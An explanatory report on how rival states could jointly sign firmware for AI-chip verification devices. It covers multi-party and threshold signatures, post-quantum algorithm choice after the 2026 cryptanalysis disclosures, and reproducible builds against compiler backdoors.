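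China summoned NVIDIA over backdoor risks in its H20 chips. The company denied that its chips contain backdoors that would "give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The summons was not in itself a finding against NVIDIA, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty.

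American lawmakers have since moved closer to requiring the tracking features. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad within a year of enactment. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic inspections.

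Another option is a location check by ping, in which a chip replies to a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far the chip can be from the server. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), described this option as relying on "secure software or firmware enabled mechanisms". If the Commerce Department chose a firmware mechanism, an American law would in effect determine part of what NVIDIA signs for its foreign customers.

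The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed, though never in writing, that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

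On 30 November NVIDIA announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data centre GPUs will have to prove where the hardware is, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reported. In early December the Chip Security Act had not yet become law, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip export measures to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

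This gives a Chinese official reason to think that NVIDIA could add a location check or a hidden off switch, and that Washington might require it to. It doesn't show that the H20 had a backdoor, and a location check that Congress debates in public is very different from a hidden off switch. If H20 firmware also needed a Chinese signature, NVIDIA could not add a function by itself. If Chinese engineers could read the source code and rebuild the binary, they could look for a backdoor in the firmware without relying on NVIDIA's denial, although they would learn little about the circuits underneath. A log could show whether Chinese customers were getting the same firmware as everyone else.

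NVIDIA's existing signature can't settle the dispute, because it proves only that NVIDIA approved the firmware, not what the firmware does.

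## Approval by several signers

Under k-of-n approval, a firmware update is valid when at least k of n named signers have signed it. Requiring both an American and a Chinese signature on H20 firmware would be the simplest case, a 2-of-2 rule. The device can enforce such a rule by storing every signer's public key and counting the valid signatures. Alternatively, the signers can hold shares of one private key and cooperate to make a single signature, called a threshold signature.

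### Counting separate signatures

The pseudocode from Petrie and Aarne counts separate signatures. The device stores a number k and a list that pairs each signer's name with a public key. An update arrives as a binary with any number of signatures, each labelled with a name. Suppose the list holds the three blocs, k is 3, and version 13 arrives with five signatures.

1. The device hashes the binary. It will check every signature against this one hash.
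2. The label on the first signature is A. Bloc A is on the list and the signature is good, so the count is 1.
3. The second signature is also labelled A. The device has already counted Bloc A and skips it.
4. The third is labelled D. Nobody called D is on the list, so the device skips that too.
5. The fourth is a good signature from Bloc B, and the count rises to 2.
6. The fifth is from Bloc C, whose engineers signed a slightly different build of version 13. The hash doesn't match, the count stays at 2, and the device rejects the update.

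The duplicate check in step 3 is easy to get wrong. In 2020 the maintainers of The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure software updates, fixed a fault in their reference software. It had counted repeated signatures from one key separately, so a thief with a single key could have met any threshold. Petrie and Aarne's version avoids this fault, but it compares names rather than keys. If a factory entered the same public key for Blocs B and C, whoever held the private key could submit one signature under both names. A device should therefore also refuse a list in which a key appears twice.

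The signatures cover only the hash of the binary. If the version number is in a separate, unsigned file, a host can relabel version 12 as version 14 and get past the rollback counter. If the expiry date is outside the binary, the host can extend it. The blocs might all sign a debugging build for laboratory units that prints out all the data the processor handles. Without a device type in the signed image, that build would also run in a data centre. The pseudocode doesn't check any of these fields, so engineers would have to put them inside the image and make the device check them before it installs anything.

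The code for counting signatures is small enough to run on cheap hardware. Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* presents an open-source bootloader that counts signatures on an ordinary microcontroller, needs no special security module, and loads updates from a microSD card.

### One signature from several key shares

Threshold signatures rely on a method for dividing a secret, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979. Suppose any two of the three blocs should be able to sign, and the private key is 7. A dealer picks a random straight line whose height at x = 0 is 7, such as 7 + 3x. Bloc A gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. Bloc B gets the height at x = 2, which is 13, and Bloc C gets the height at x = 3, which is 16.

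Any two blocs can now work out the key. A's 10 and B's 13 show that the line rises by 3 at each step, so its starting height, which is the key, must be 7. A single point fits a line from any starting height. Real schemes use remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that a single share gives no hint of the key. If the rule required three signers, the dealer would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. For k signers, the curve is a polynomial of degree k − 1.

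The dealer is a problem for rivals, because a dealer who remembers the 7 can sign anything alone. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each bloc picks its own secret line, gives every other bloc one point on it, and adds up the points it receives:

| | Bloc A's share (x = 1) | Bloc B's share (x = 2) | Bloc C's share (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's line, 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| From B's line, 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
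| From C's line, 1 + x | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The shares are the same as before. The key is still 7, the sum of 2, 4 and 1, but nobody has computed it. A full protocol also needs a way to detect a bloc that hands out points from different lines.

The blocs shouldn't reassemble the key to sign, since whoever did so would then know it. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a way to sign without doing this. Each signer multiplies its share by a weight that depends on who else is taking part. For Blocs A and B the weights are 2 and −1, because 2 × 10 − 1 × 13 = 7. A simplified run looks like this:

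1. Bloc A picks a secret one-time number, 4, and Bloc B picks 6. Each publishes a commitment, a disguised form of the number that nobody can reverse.
2. A coordinator sends both blocs the firmware and the commitments. Each bloc hashes these together with the group's public key and gets the same "challenge", say 5.
3. Bloc A returns 4 + 2 × 10 × 5 = 104. Bloc B returns 6 − 1 × 13 × 5 = −59.
4. The coordinator adds the two answers and gets 45.

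A single signer with the key 7 and the one-time number 10 would also have produced 45, since 10 + 7 × 5 = 45. The device can therefore check the result with ordinary code for one signature and one public key, and neither bloc has revealed its share.

Each one-time number must be used only once. If Bloc A reused its 4 with a challenge of 6, it would return 124. Anyone who also had its earlier answer of 104 could subtract the two, halve the difference of 20, and learn A's share. In the full protocol, each signer uses two one-time numbers and ties one of them to the file and the list of participants, which protects against forgery attacks on earlier schemes.

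A FROST signing attempt fails if any participating bloc refuses to finish it or sends a faulty answer. The coordinator can test each answer to identify who sent a bad one, then start again with a different set of signers if enough are willing.

### Why rivals may prefer separate signatures

| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Size | k signatures, and n public keys on the device | One signature and one public key |
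| Accountability | Anyone with the file can see who signed | The signature doesn't show who took part |
| Replacing a signer | Every device needs a new list of keys | The holders issue new shares, and devices stay as they are |
| Code on the device | A signature check, a list and a counter | A signature check |
| Work for the signers | Each signs alone, when it likes | At least k take part in two rounds of messages |

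Saving space is rarely a good reason to choose a threshold signature. With separate Ed25519 signatures, a type FROST can also produce, a 3-of-5 rule needs 352 bytes for three signatures and five public keys. The total grows if the treaty chooses an algorithm with larger signatures.

The more important difference between separate signatures and a threshold signature is accountability. Suppose two of the three blocs can approve an update, and version 13 turns out to leak data from Bloc C's data centres. Separate signatures would show that Blocs A and B had approved it. With a threshold signature, each of them could deny taking part and blame the other two. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature is enough to prove that somebody signed an update, but proving that somebody did not sign would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key. A bloc with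 a share of a threshold key might need such evidence to show that it didn't approve the update.

Collusion also does more lasting damage with a threshold key than with separate keys. If Blocs A and B pool their shares once, they learn the 7, and either can then sign every later version alone. With separate keys, they would have to agree on each false update, unless one gave the other its private key.

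Replacing a signer by issuing new shares of the same key does not disable the old ones. If Bloc C left the treaty and the others issued new shares, C's old share and a copy of A's old share could still produce a valid signature. The remaining blocs would have to trust each other to erase their old shares. A list of public keys is slower to change, but inspectors can read it on a sample of devices, and a device can include it in its attestation report.

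Threshold signatures could still bring a chip that can check only one signature under a k-of-n rule without new hardware, but if NVIDIA divided one of its existing signing keys, nobody could be sure that it hadn't kept a copy. They are better suited to use within a bloc. Bloc A could divide its key among several agencies so that no single official could sign for it, and devices would still count one signature from Bloc A.

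### How many signatures to require

An attacker needs k signers to forge an update under a k-of-n rule. If n − k + 1 signers refuse or are absent, only k − 1 remain and the update is blocked. Under a 3-of-5 rule, forging and blocking each take three signers. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so with n fixed, raising k makes forgery harder and blocking easier.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each signer in a given period, each signer has a 10% chance of being unavailable when an update is ready, and the signers fail independently.

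| Rule | Signers needed to forge | Signers needed to block | Chance of forgery | Chance of a blocked update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The 3-of-5 figure for forgery is the chance that the attacker compromises three, four or five signers:

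10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

A 3-of-5 rule does better than a single signer in both columns. A 5-of-5 rule makes forgery almost impossible but would delay two updates in five. The three blocs' rule, 3-of-3, would delay more than a quarter of updates by chance alone. A 2-of-3 rule would reduce that share to below 3%, but it lets any two blocs overrule the third.

Signers often don't fail independently. All five might keep their keys in the same model of security module, or review the code with the same flawed tool. If there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw exposes every signer at once, the chance of forgery under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and it remains at least 1% even under 5-of-5. Five agencies of one government may also have to obey the same secret order. Signers add the most protection when they use different equipment and answer to different governments.

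Refusals are even less random. Bloc C has decided not to sign version 13 and will refuse again next week. If an ally of Bloc C also has a vote, it will probably refuse too. The 10% might apply to broken equipment or an official on leave, but it doesn't apply to a deliberate refusal.

### Roles, ceremonies and owner consent

The Update Framework (TUF) assigns different keys to different roles. The "root" role signs a list of the keys and signature threshold for every role, including itself. The "targets" role signs the sizes and hashes of the update files. The "snapshot" role signs a list of which targets versions belong together, so that an attacker can't mix pieces of different releases. The "timestamp" role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest. Each signed document includes a version number and an expiry date, two of the fields that can be missing when only the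 binary is signed.

The Update Framework (TUF) uses separate keys for separate signing roles, which limits what a thief can do with one key. The timestamp key has to be on an always-online server, but somebody who steals it can only hide new updates for a while and can't forge firmware. The root keys can stay offline. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, has five root key holders, three of whom must sign. Tolkachev considers TUF heavier than necessary for some small devices and for those that get updates from removable media.

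A longer-running example is DNSSEC. When a server looks up the numerical address for a web address, DNSSEC's signatures let it check that nobody has altered the answer. The system depends on one root key. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff and volunteers from the internet community usually meet four times a year and use this key to sign the working keys for the next three months. The root key is stored in tamper-resistant modules at two American sites. Each site has seven officers, and at least three must attend to unlock a module. Seven other people hold shares of a key for restoring backups, and five of them would have to cooperate to use it.

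The officers unlock a module that makes one ordinary signature. They don't sign separately, and the root key isn't divided into shares, so IANA can replace an officer, as it did in November 2025, without changing anything on the world's resolvers. But everybody has to trust the module, and the organisation that owns the building, to enforce the threshold. Rival states would probably not accept that for treaty devices unless they jointly controlled the building and the module.

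The latest change of the DNS root key shows how signers can all become unavailable at once. According to slides from NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, preparations began in 2020 for a change in 2021, but covid kept the volunteers from travelling. In-person ceremonies resumed in 2022. A new key made in 2023 was abandoned when its hardware reached the end of its life, and staff made another in April 2024. The root key is nominally due for replacement every five years, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), but this change came eight years after the last one.

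The switch to the new root key took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN, the body responsible for the key, announced that the switch had gone as planned and said it was looking into reports of some affected systems (JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

Two other systems require the owner's consent for an update. Caliptra's 2-of-2 rule requires one signature from the manufacturer and one from the owner, so a second signature from the manufacturer can't replace the owner's. A treaty could combine fixed roles with a minimum number of signatures, for example by requiring signatures from the host and any two other blocs.

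On Google's Pixel 2, an Android phone from 2017, a security chip checks the owner's passcode, and Google's signature is not enough to update that chip's firmware unless someone also enters the passcode. A repair shop can force an update without the passcode, but this erases the secrets that decrypt the owner's data. A government that ordered Google to sign weakened firmware for one locked phone would therefore still need the passcode it was trying to find. Android's compatibility rules recommend the same arrangement for security chips in other companies' phones.

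On a treaty device, owner consent would protect the host from hostile firmware in much the same way. It would also let the host reject any repair. That would be less of a problem for an agreement that only verifies past use than for one that enforces limits.

### Different thresholds and new signers

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changes to a parameter file, provided the new values stay within a set range. The blocs could have written version 12 this way, with the limit on training runs in a parameter file and an agreed range of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Any two blocs could then have changed the limit within that range, while all three would have had to sign new code. Bloc C could have signed the repaired counter in version 13 without accepting a lower limit, but it would already have given up its veto over limits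 within the range.

The device must determine the type of update from the file's contents rather than a label, because two blocs could label new code as a parameter change. It should apply the higher threshold unless the file contains only permitted values.

The list of signers needs at least as much protection as the code. Under a plain 2-of-3 rule, Blocs A and B could approve a version 14 that deletes Bloc C's key, and C could not vote on version 15. They could also lower k, the number of signatures required, to 1. A high threshold for code gives little protection if a smaller group, including one with emergency powers, can change the threshold.

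Under TUF's stricter procedure, a new root document needs enough signatures from the old root keys to meet the old threshold, and enough from the new root keys to meet the new one. The old signers therefore approve their successors, and the successors prove that they hold working keys. A device that has been offline for a year goes through each root document it missed in order, so it can check every handover.

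DNSSEC adds a waiting period. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that the current root key signs the new one, and resolvers then observe the new key in the root zone before they trust it. ICANN says they wait 30 days and reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the latest key before the switch. A treaty device could likewise wait 30 days before applying an approved change of signers. If Blocs A and B tried to remove Bloc C, C would have that time to object or switch off its devices.

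These rules work only if the firmware can't overwrite them. After Tolkachev's talk, a questioner asked what would stop firmware with two valid maintainer signatures from rewriting the memory that holds the bootloader and the keys. Tolkachev conceded that the microcontroller's hardware could not fully prevent this. The design assumed that the key holders were "not expected to fight or compete against each other", which is a poor assumption for Blocs A, B and C. Their devices would need separate hardware that lets only the update component write to the list of signers and the thresholds. Without it, any group able to approve ordinary firmware could use that firmware to remove the other signers.

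## Signature algorithms for keys fixed in hardware

An update can install a new list of signers, but it can't change how the device checks the first signature, because that code is in ROM. If somebody learns to forge that type of signature, they can load firmware that the ROM accepts, and no later update can fix this, because the forger can replace the update too.

A signature algorithm fixed in hardware has to stay secure for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build flexHEG hardware into all the leading AI chips, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A signature check that engineers choose in late 2026 could still be going into new data centres in the early 2030s, so it would have to withstand attacks discovered after they chose it.

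### Three families of signature

An elliptic-curve public key is a point on a curve. The signer computes it by adding a starting point to itself a secret number of times. Nobody has published a practical way to recover the secret number from the public key with an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it, but none exists yet. Ed25519 and ECDSA both use elliptic-curve keys, and ECDSA runs on curves such as P-256 and P-384.

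ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, protects its secret key with equations that contain small errors. From 2a + b = 11 and a + b = 7, anyone can work out that a is 4 and b is 3. If each total might be off by one or two, several answers fit. With a thousand or more unknowns, nobody knows a practical way to find the right answer, even with a quantum computer. Mathematicians study this problem through lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-DSA's equations follow a repeating pattern, which keeps the keys small but adds structure that an attacker might exploit.

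The security of hash-based signatures depends on little more than nobody being able to run a hash function backwards. Firmware signing already relies on a hash function, so these signatures add almost no new assumptions. LMS and XMSS require the signer to keep track of which one-time keys it has used. SLH-DSA doesn't, but its signatures are much larger.

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
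|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
| ECDSA on P-384 | 96 | 96 |
| ML-DSA-44, the smallest version | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87, the largest version | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| LMS, for up to 32,768 signatures | 48 | 1,620 |
| XMSS, for up to 1,024 signatures | 68 | 2,500 |
| SLH-DSA-128s, the smallest version | 32 | 7,856 |

### One-time keys

LMS and XMSS are built from keys that can each safely sign only once. In a toy version, the firmware's hash is a single digit from 0 to 3. Bloc A picks two secret numbers, x and c, hashes each three times, and publishes the two final results. To sign a file whose hash is d, it reveals x hashed d times and c hashed 3 − d times.

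1. Bloc A signs a file with digit 0. It reveals x itself, and c hashed three times. The device hashes x three times and finds that both values match the published ones.
2. A forger has a file with digit 1, which needs x hashed once and c hashed twice. The forger knows x and can hash it, but would have to run the hash function backwards to get c hashed twice.
3. Bloc A mistakenly uses the same key again, for a file with digit 2. It reveals x hashed twice, and c hashed once.
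4. The forger hashes x once and hashes the newly revealed value of c once more. The result is a valid signature on a file that Bloc A never saw.

Real LMS divides the hash into dozens of digits, but a reused key fails in the same way.

To sign many files, the signer makes thousands of one-time keys and hashes their public halves together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. That last hash is the public key that goes into the device. Each signature includes one extra hash per level of pairing so the device can recompute the last hash. Fifteen levels give 32,768 signatures, enough for one a day for almost 90 years.

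The signer therefore has to record which key comes next. Cryptographers call this record the state, and it is easy to lose. Suppose Bloc A backs up its signing computer when key 38 is next, signs two more files, and then has a disk failure. If it restores the backup, it will sign the next two files with keys 38 and 39 again.

NIST's rules for LMS and XMSS, in SP 800-208, are meant to prevent this. The signer must generate keys and signatures inside a validated hardware module. The module must save its new state before it releases a signature, and it must never export the private key. NIST recommends the two schemes mainly for long-lived products whose algorithm would be impractical to change later, and a treaty device fits that description well.

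### Backups and shared signing

The ban on exporting keys rules out the usual kind of backup. The keepers of the DNS root key can restore it from encrypted copies, but under SP 800-208 an LMS key can't leave its module even in encrypted form. If a fire destroyed Bloc C's only module, Bloc C could never sign again, and under a 3-of-3 rule no guarantee processor would ever accept another update.

Each bloc therefore needs several modules from the start. The factory can install a public key from each module, or the bloc can use a two-level tree, in which one module signs the public keys of several others. The tree needs only one public key in the device, but every update carries an extra signature. The bloc must also set up the spare modules while the top module still works.

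Sharing one key among several signers is harder still. A dealer could split every one-time key in advance and hand out the pieces, but rivals would have to trust the dealer, and all the signers would have to agree on which key comes next. SLH-DSA avoids the counter by choosing from so many keys that harmful reuse is very unlikely, but each signature takes around a hundred thousand hash computations or more. Signers who didn't want to reveal their shares would have to perform those computations jointly on hidden data, which is very slow.

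FROST works because signers can add their partial signatures together. ML-DSA also adds a random mask to a value that depends on the private key, but some totals would reveal information about the key. Suppose the secret value lies between −2 and 2 and the mask between −10 and 10. A total of 11 would show that the secret value is at least 1, so the signer would discard any total outside −8 to 8 and start again. ML-DSA-87 takes about four attempts on average. A group of signers would have to check whether their combined total was safe without revealing it to one another if it was not.

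Cryptographers have designed threshold versions of ML-DSA for small groups of signers, and the resulting signatures pass ordinary ML-DSA verification. NIST's call for threshold schemes, which reached its second draft in March 2025, covers both ML-DSA and elliptic-curve signatures. The call gathers designs for study, and any standard would come later.

Separate signatures avoid the problem but take more space. A 3-of-5 rule needs 352 bytes with Ed25519 and 26,841 bytes with ML-DSA-87, which is still small compared with a typical firmware file.

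### The American timetable

CNSA 2.0 is the NSA's list of approved algorithms for US national security systems. For firmware signing, it allows LMS, XMSS and ML-DSA-87, but not SLH-DSA. The NSA put firmware early in the schedule because it is hard to change later. It asked vendors to prefer the new algorithms for software and firmware signing by 2025 and to use only those by 2030. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

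Other federal systems follow a June 2026 executive order. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it requires high-value systems to adopt quantum-resistant signatures by 2031 and agencies to finish the whole transition by 2035. Otto instead gives the final deadline as 2030.

CNSA 2.0 does not bind rivals of the United States. A state that suspects the NSA of having weakened earlier standards may not want CNSA 2.0 to determine which algorithms go into a shared device.

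### The discoveries of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found by an unreleased AI model, on structured lattices, the kind that ML-DSA uses. The attack needs a quantum computer. Its running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured block of equations, and cryptographers had expected much faster growth. Doubling n from 256 to 512 would multiply the work by 2^17 if it were exactly n^(log₂ n), compared with 2^256 if it were 2^n.

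This gives little indication of how much computation an attack would take at the sizes in use. ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and adds more blocks to increase security. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest version of ML-DSA, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. But in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group also considers it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, and can't yet say whether they will make the standards easier to break. It advises users to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.

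In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) recommended that people already using ML-DSA do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. This advice suits software, which its owner can change later. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also called for an urgent review of existing projections.

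On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

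Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. They also haven't said whether the discoveries break those algorithms or only weaken them, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

The NSA advises operators to look for uses of EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, and of elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds support for Valsorda's reading in Google's plan for Chrome to stop trusting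 P-256 for the intermediate certificates used to authenticate websites while continuing to trust 2,048-bit RSA.

A treaty device should not depend on 256-bit elliptic curves. The evidence that they have a weakness is circumstantial, but the case against them was already strong because a quantum computer would break them, and a designer loses very little by avoiding them now.

Device keys need the same care as firmware keys. Garrett says that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, and suggests that a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong one on a disk if breaking the weak key costs more than extracting the strong one. Under a treaty, the host may be a government with a very large budget. If it could break P-256, it could work out a device's private key from the public key and forge reports without opening the enclosure.

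The disclosure is also a problem for rivals, because the companies told the US government about the weaknesses and everybody else still has to guess what they are. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticises this secrecy and reports that the NSA has since halted the labs' AI cryptography research. If only Bloc A knew how to forge the type of signature that all three blocs used, it could also sign for Blocs B and C, and a 3-of-3 rule would not protect them.

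### Requiring signatures from two families

A device can require each bloc to sign every update twice, with algorithms from different families, so that a forger has to break both. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody breaks ML-DSA during the device's life and a 1% chance for LMS. If the two events are independent, the chance that both are broken is 0.05%. The device must insist on both signatures, because if it accepted either one alone, a forger would need to break only one algorithm, and the chance of that would be about 6%.

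Each bloc has reason to protect its own approval with two signature families. Using one family per bloc, such as ML-DSA for Bloc A, LMS for Bloc B and SLH-DSA for Bloc C, would take fewer signatures, and forging all three approvals would still require three separate breaks. But if somebody broke ML-DSA, Bloc A would lose its veto, because Blocs B and C could approve an update and forge Bloc A's signature.

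| Each bloc's pair | Signatures from three blocs (bytes) | If ML-DSA fails | Signers must track state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-87 and P-384 | 14,169 | Safe only until a quantum computer, or another attack, breaks P-384 | No |
| ML-DSA-87 and LMS | 18,741 | The hash-based signature still protects updates | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-128s | 37,449 | The hash-based signature still protects updates | No |

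ML-DSA with LMS looks like the best fit for treaty firmware. The blocs would sign only a few updates a year, so tracking the LMS state should be manageable with enough spare modules. SLH-DSA would suit a bloc that worried more about losing track of that state than about 19 extra kilobytes. Newer versions of Caliptra already combine families by checking a P-384 signature together with either an LMS or an ML-DSA signature.

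Storage and speed are minor concerns for a processor that sits beside an AI chip. Checking an LMS signature takes several hundred hashes, and carefully written software can check an ML-DSA signature in a few kilobytes of working memory. Storage and speed would matter more on a small microcontroller.

The extra ROM code is a bigger concern because nobody can fix errors in it after manufacture. Both checks have to be in ROM. Moving the ML-DSA check into updatable firmware would save ROM, but anyone who could forge the LMS signature could then replace that firmware and remove the check. The rival blocs' engineers have to review both checks before the factory makes the first chip.

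## Reproducible builds

Blocs B and C can review version 13's source code, but they sign the binary that Bloc A's compiler made from it. Malicious code on a build machine can alter the binary and leave the source code clean, as Sunspot did at SolarWinds.

Brotz calls a bit-for-bit check against a trusted copy an exact comparison. The same source code can produce different binaries, depending on the compiler and its settings, so checking a binary against its source code usually requires a functional comparison, which leaves some doubt.

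A reproducible build removes this difficulty. If everybody uses the same compiler with the same settings and nothing else varies, the source code always compiles to the same binary. Bloc B can then build the binary itself and compare it with Bloc A's bit for bit.

### From source code to signature

Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the chosen output files exactly. The environment includes the compiler, other tools and libraries, and their versions and settings. For version 13, the procedure would be:

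1. Bloc A sends out the source code, and all three blocs confirm that they have the same hash for it.
2. The blocs agree on the build instructions and on a list of every tool and library, with its version and hash.
3. Each bloc obtains the tools and builds the binary on its own machines.
4. The blocs compare the hashes of their binaries.
5. If all three match, the blocs sign. If not, nobody signs until they have explained the difference.

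Step 1 includes a hash because "the source code of version 13" can refer to more than one set of files. In the xz backdoor of 2024, an attacker added a malicious build script to the release archive of a widely used compression program but left it out of the public repository, where most reviewers would look. In a study of 2,984 Python packages by Li, Jiang and colleagues, summarised in Reproducible Builds (2026), version labels adequately identified the matching code in the public repository for only about 85% of the packages.

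For step 3, Bloc A could make a match almost certain by sending everyone a virtual machine with all the tools installed. But if that virtual machine contained a program like Sunspot, all three blocs would produce the same altered binary. It is safer for each bloc to collect the tools itself, although this makes innocent mismatches more likely.

### Why honest builds differ

Build tools pick up details from the machine they run on. Reproducible Builds' *Deterministic build systems* recommends keeping inputs and outputs stable and taking as little as possible from the environment.

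| Cause | How it changes the binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current date into the file | Use a fixed date |
| File order | Two disks list the same files in different orders | Sort the list |
| Build path | The file records the name of the folder it came from | Use the same folder, or leave the name out |
| Parallel jobs | Jobs finish in varying order, and a tool joins the results in that order | Sort the results first |
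| Randomness | A tool puts a random number in the file | Calculate the number from the source code |
| Machine details | The file records the number of processor cores or the system version | Hide these details or set them by hand |

Timestamps are the biggest problem, according to Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps*. The project's main remedy is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 (1796083200 for midnight UTC on 1 December 2026). Tools that support the setting use this date instead of the current one. For other tools, engineers can remove the dates afterwards or load a library that always gives the same time. The library can cause trouble if the build needs to measure elapsed time. In the Tor Browser, it clashed with parallel compilation and made the builds differ.

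Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, searched for common causes in 86,317 packages that did not match when rebuilt. They found build dates in 14.8%, and environment settings, random build identifiers and system details in about 1% to 2% each. These four causes explained fewer than a fifth of the failures. The packages came from Nix, a software collection that already uses SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which may be why dates were not more common.

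### A mismatch in version 13

Suppose Bloc A's hash for version 13 begins 7c1e and Bloc B's begins e093. The hashes don't reveal whether the binaries differ in one byte or in half of them, so Bloc B's engineers use diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two files and displays the differences. They find "1 December" in one binary and "3 December" in the other, and the same two pieces of code in opposite orders. After the blocs set the same date and sort the files, both get a hash that begins 51d8.

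Differences between builds need to be traced even when they look harmless. Levsen (2026) warns in *reproduce.debian.net* that there might be backdoors among the unexplained differences. The signatures also have to cover the same hash, so even a different date would stop the update. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* acknowledges that tracing a difference to a date or a user name can be difficult.

Suppose Bloc C's build still doesn't match the other two, and diffoscope finds 60 differing bytes in the counter. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* describes how several builders can agree on a correct result and treat any other result as suspect. But rivals shouldn't settle the mismatch by majority vote, because Blocs A and B may have downloaded the same infected tool, in which case Bloc C has the only clean binary.

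### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

If all three blocs use the same malicious compiler, their hashes will match and every binary will contain the same backdoor. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how this can happen even when the compiler's own source code is clean.

The C compiler is written in C, so programmers need an existing compiler binary to make a new one. The old binary can pass on information that is no longer in the source code. Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, a character that C programmers write as \v and computers store as the number 11. At first, the compiler's source code must contain the number 11. Once a compiler binary translates \v to 11, a programmer can replace the 11 in the source code with \v, and each new binary will get the number from the previous one.

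Thompson used the same trick for an attack:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that recognises the login program and inserts a secret password.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both of these additions.
3. The attacker compiles this version and installs it as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source code. The installed binary puts them back each time somebody recompiles the compiler.

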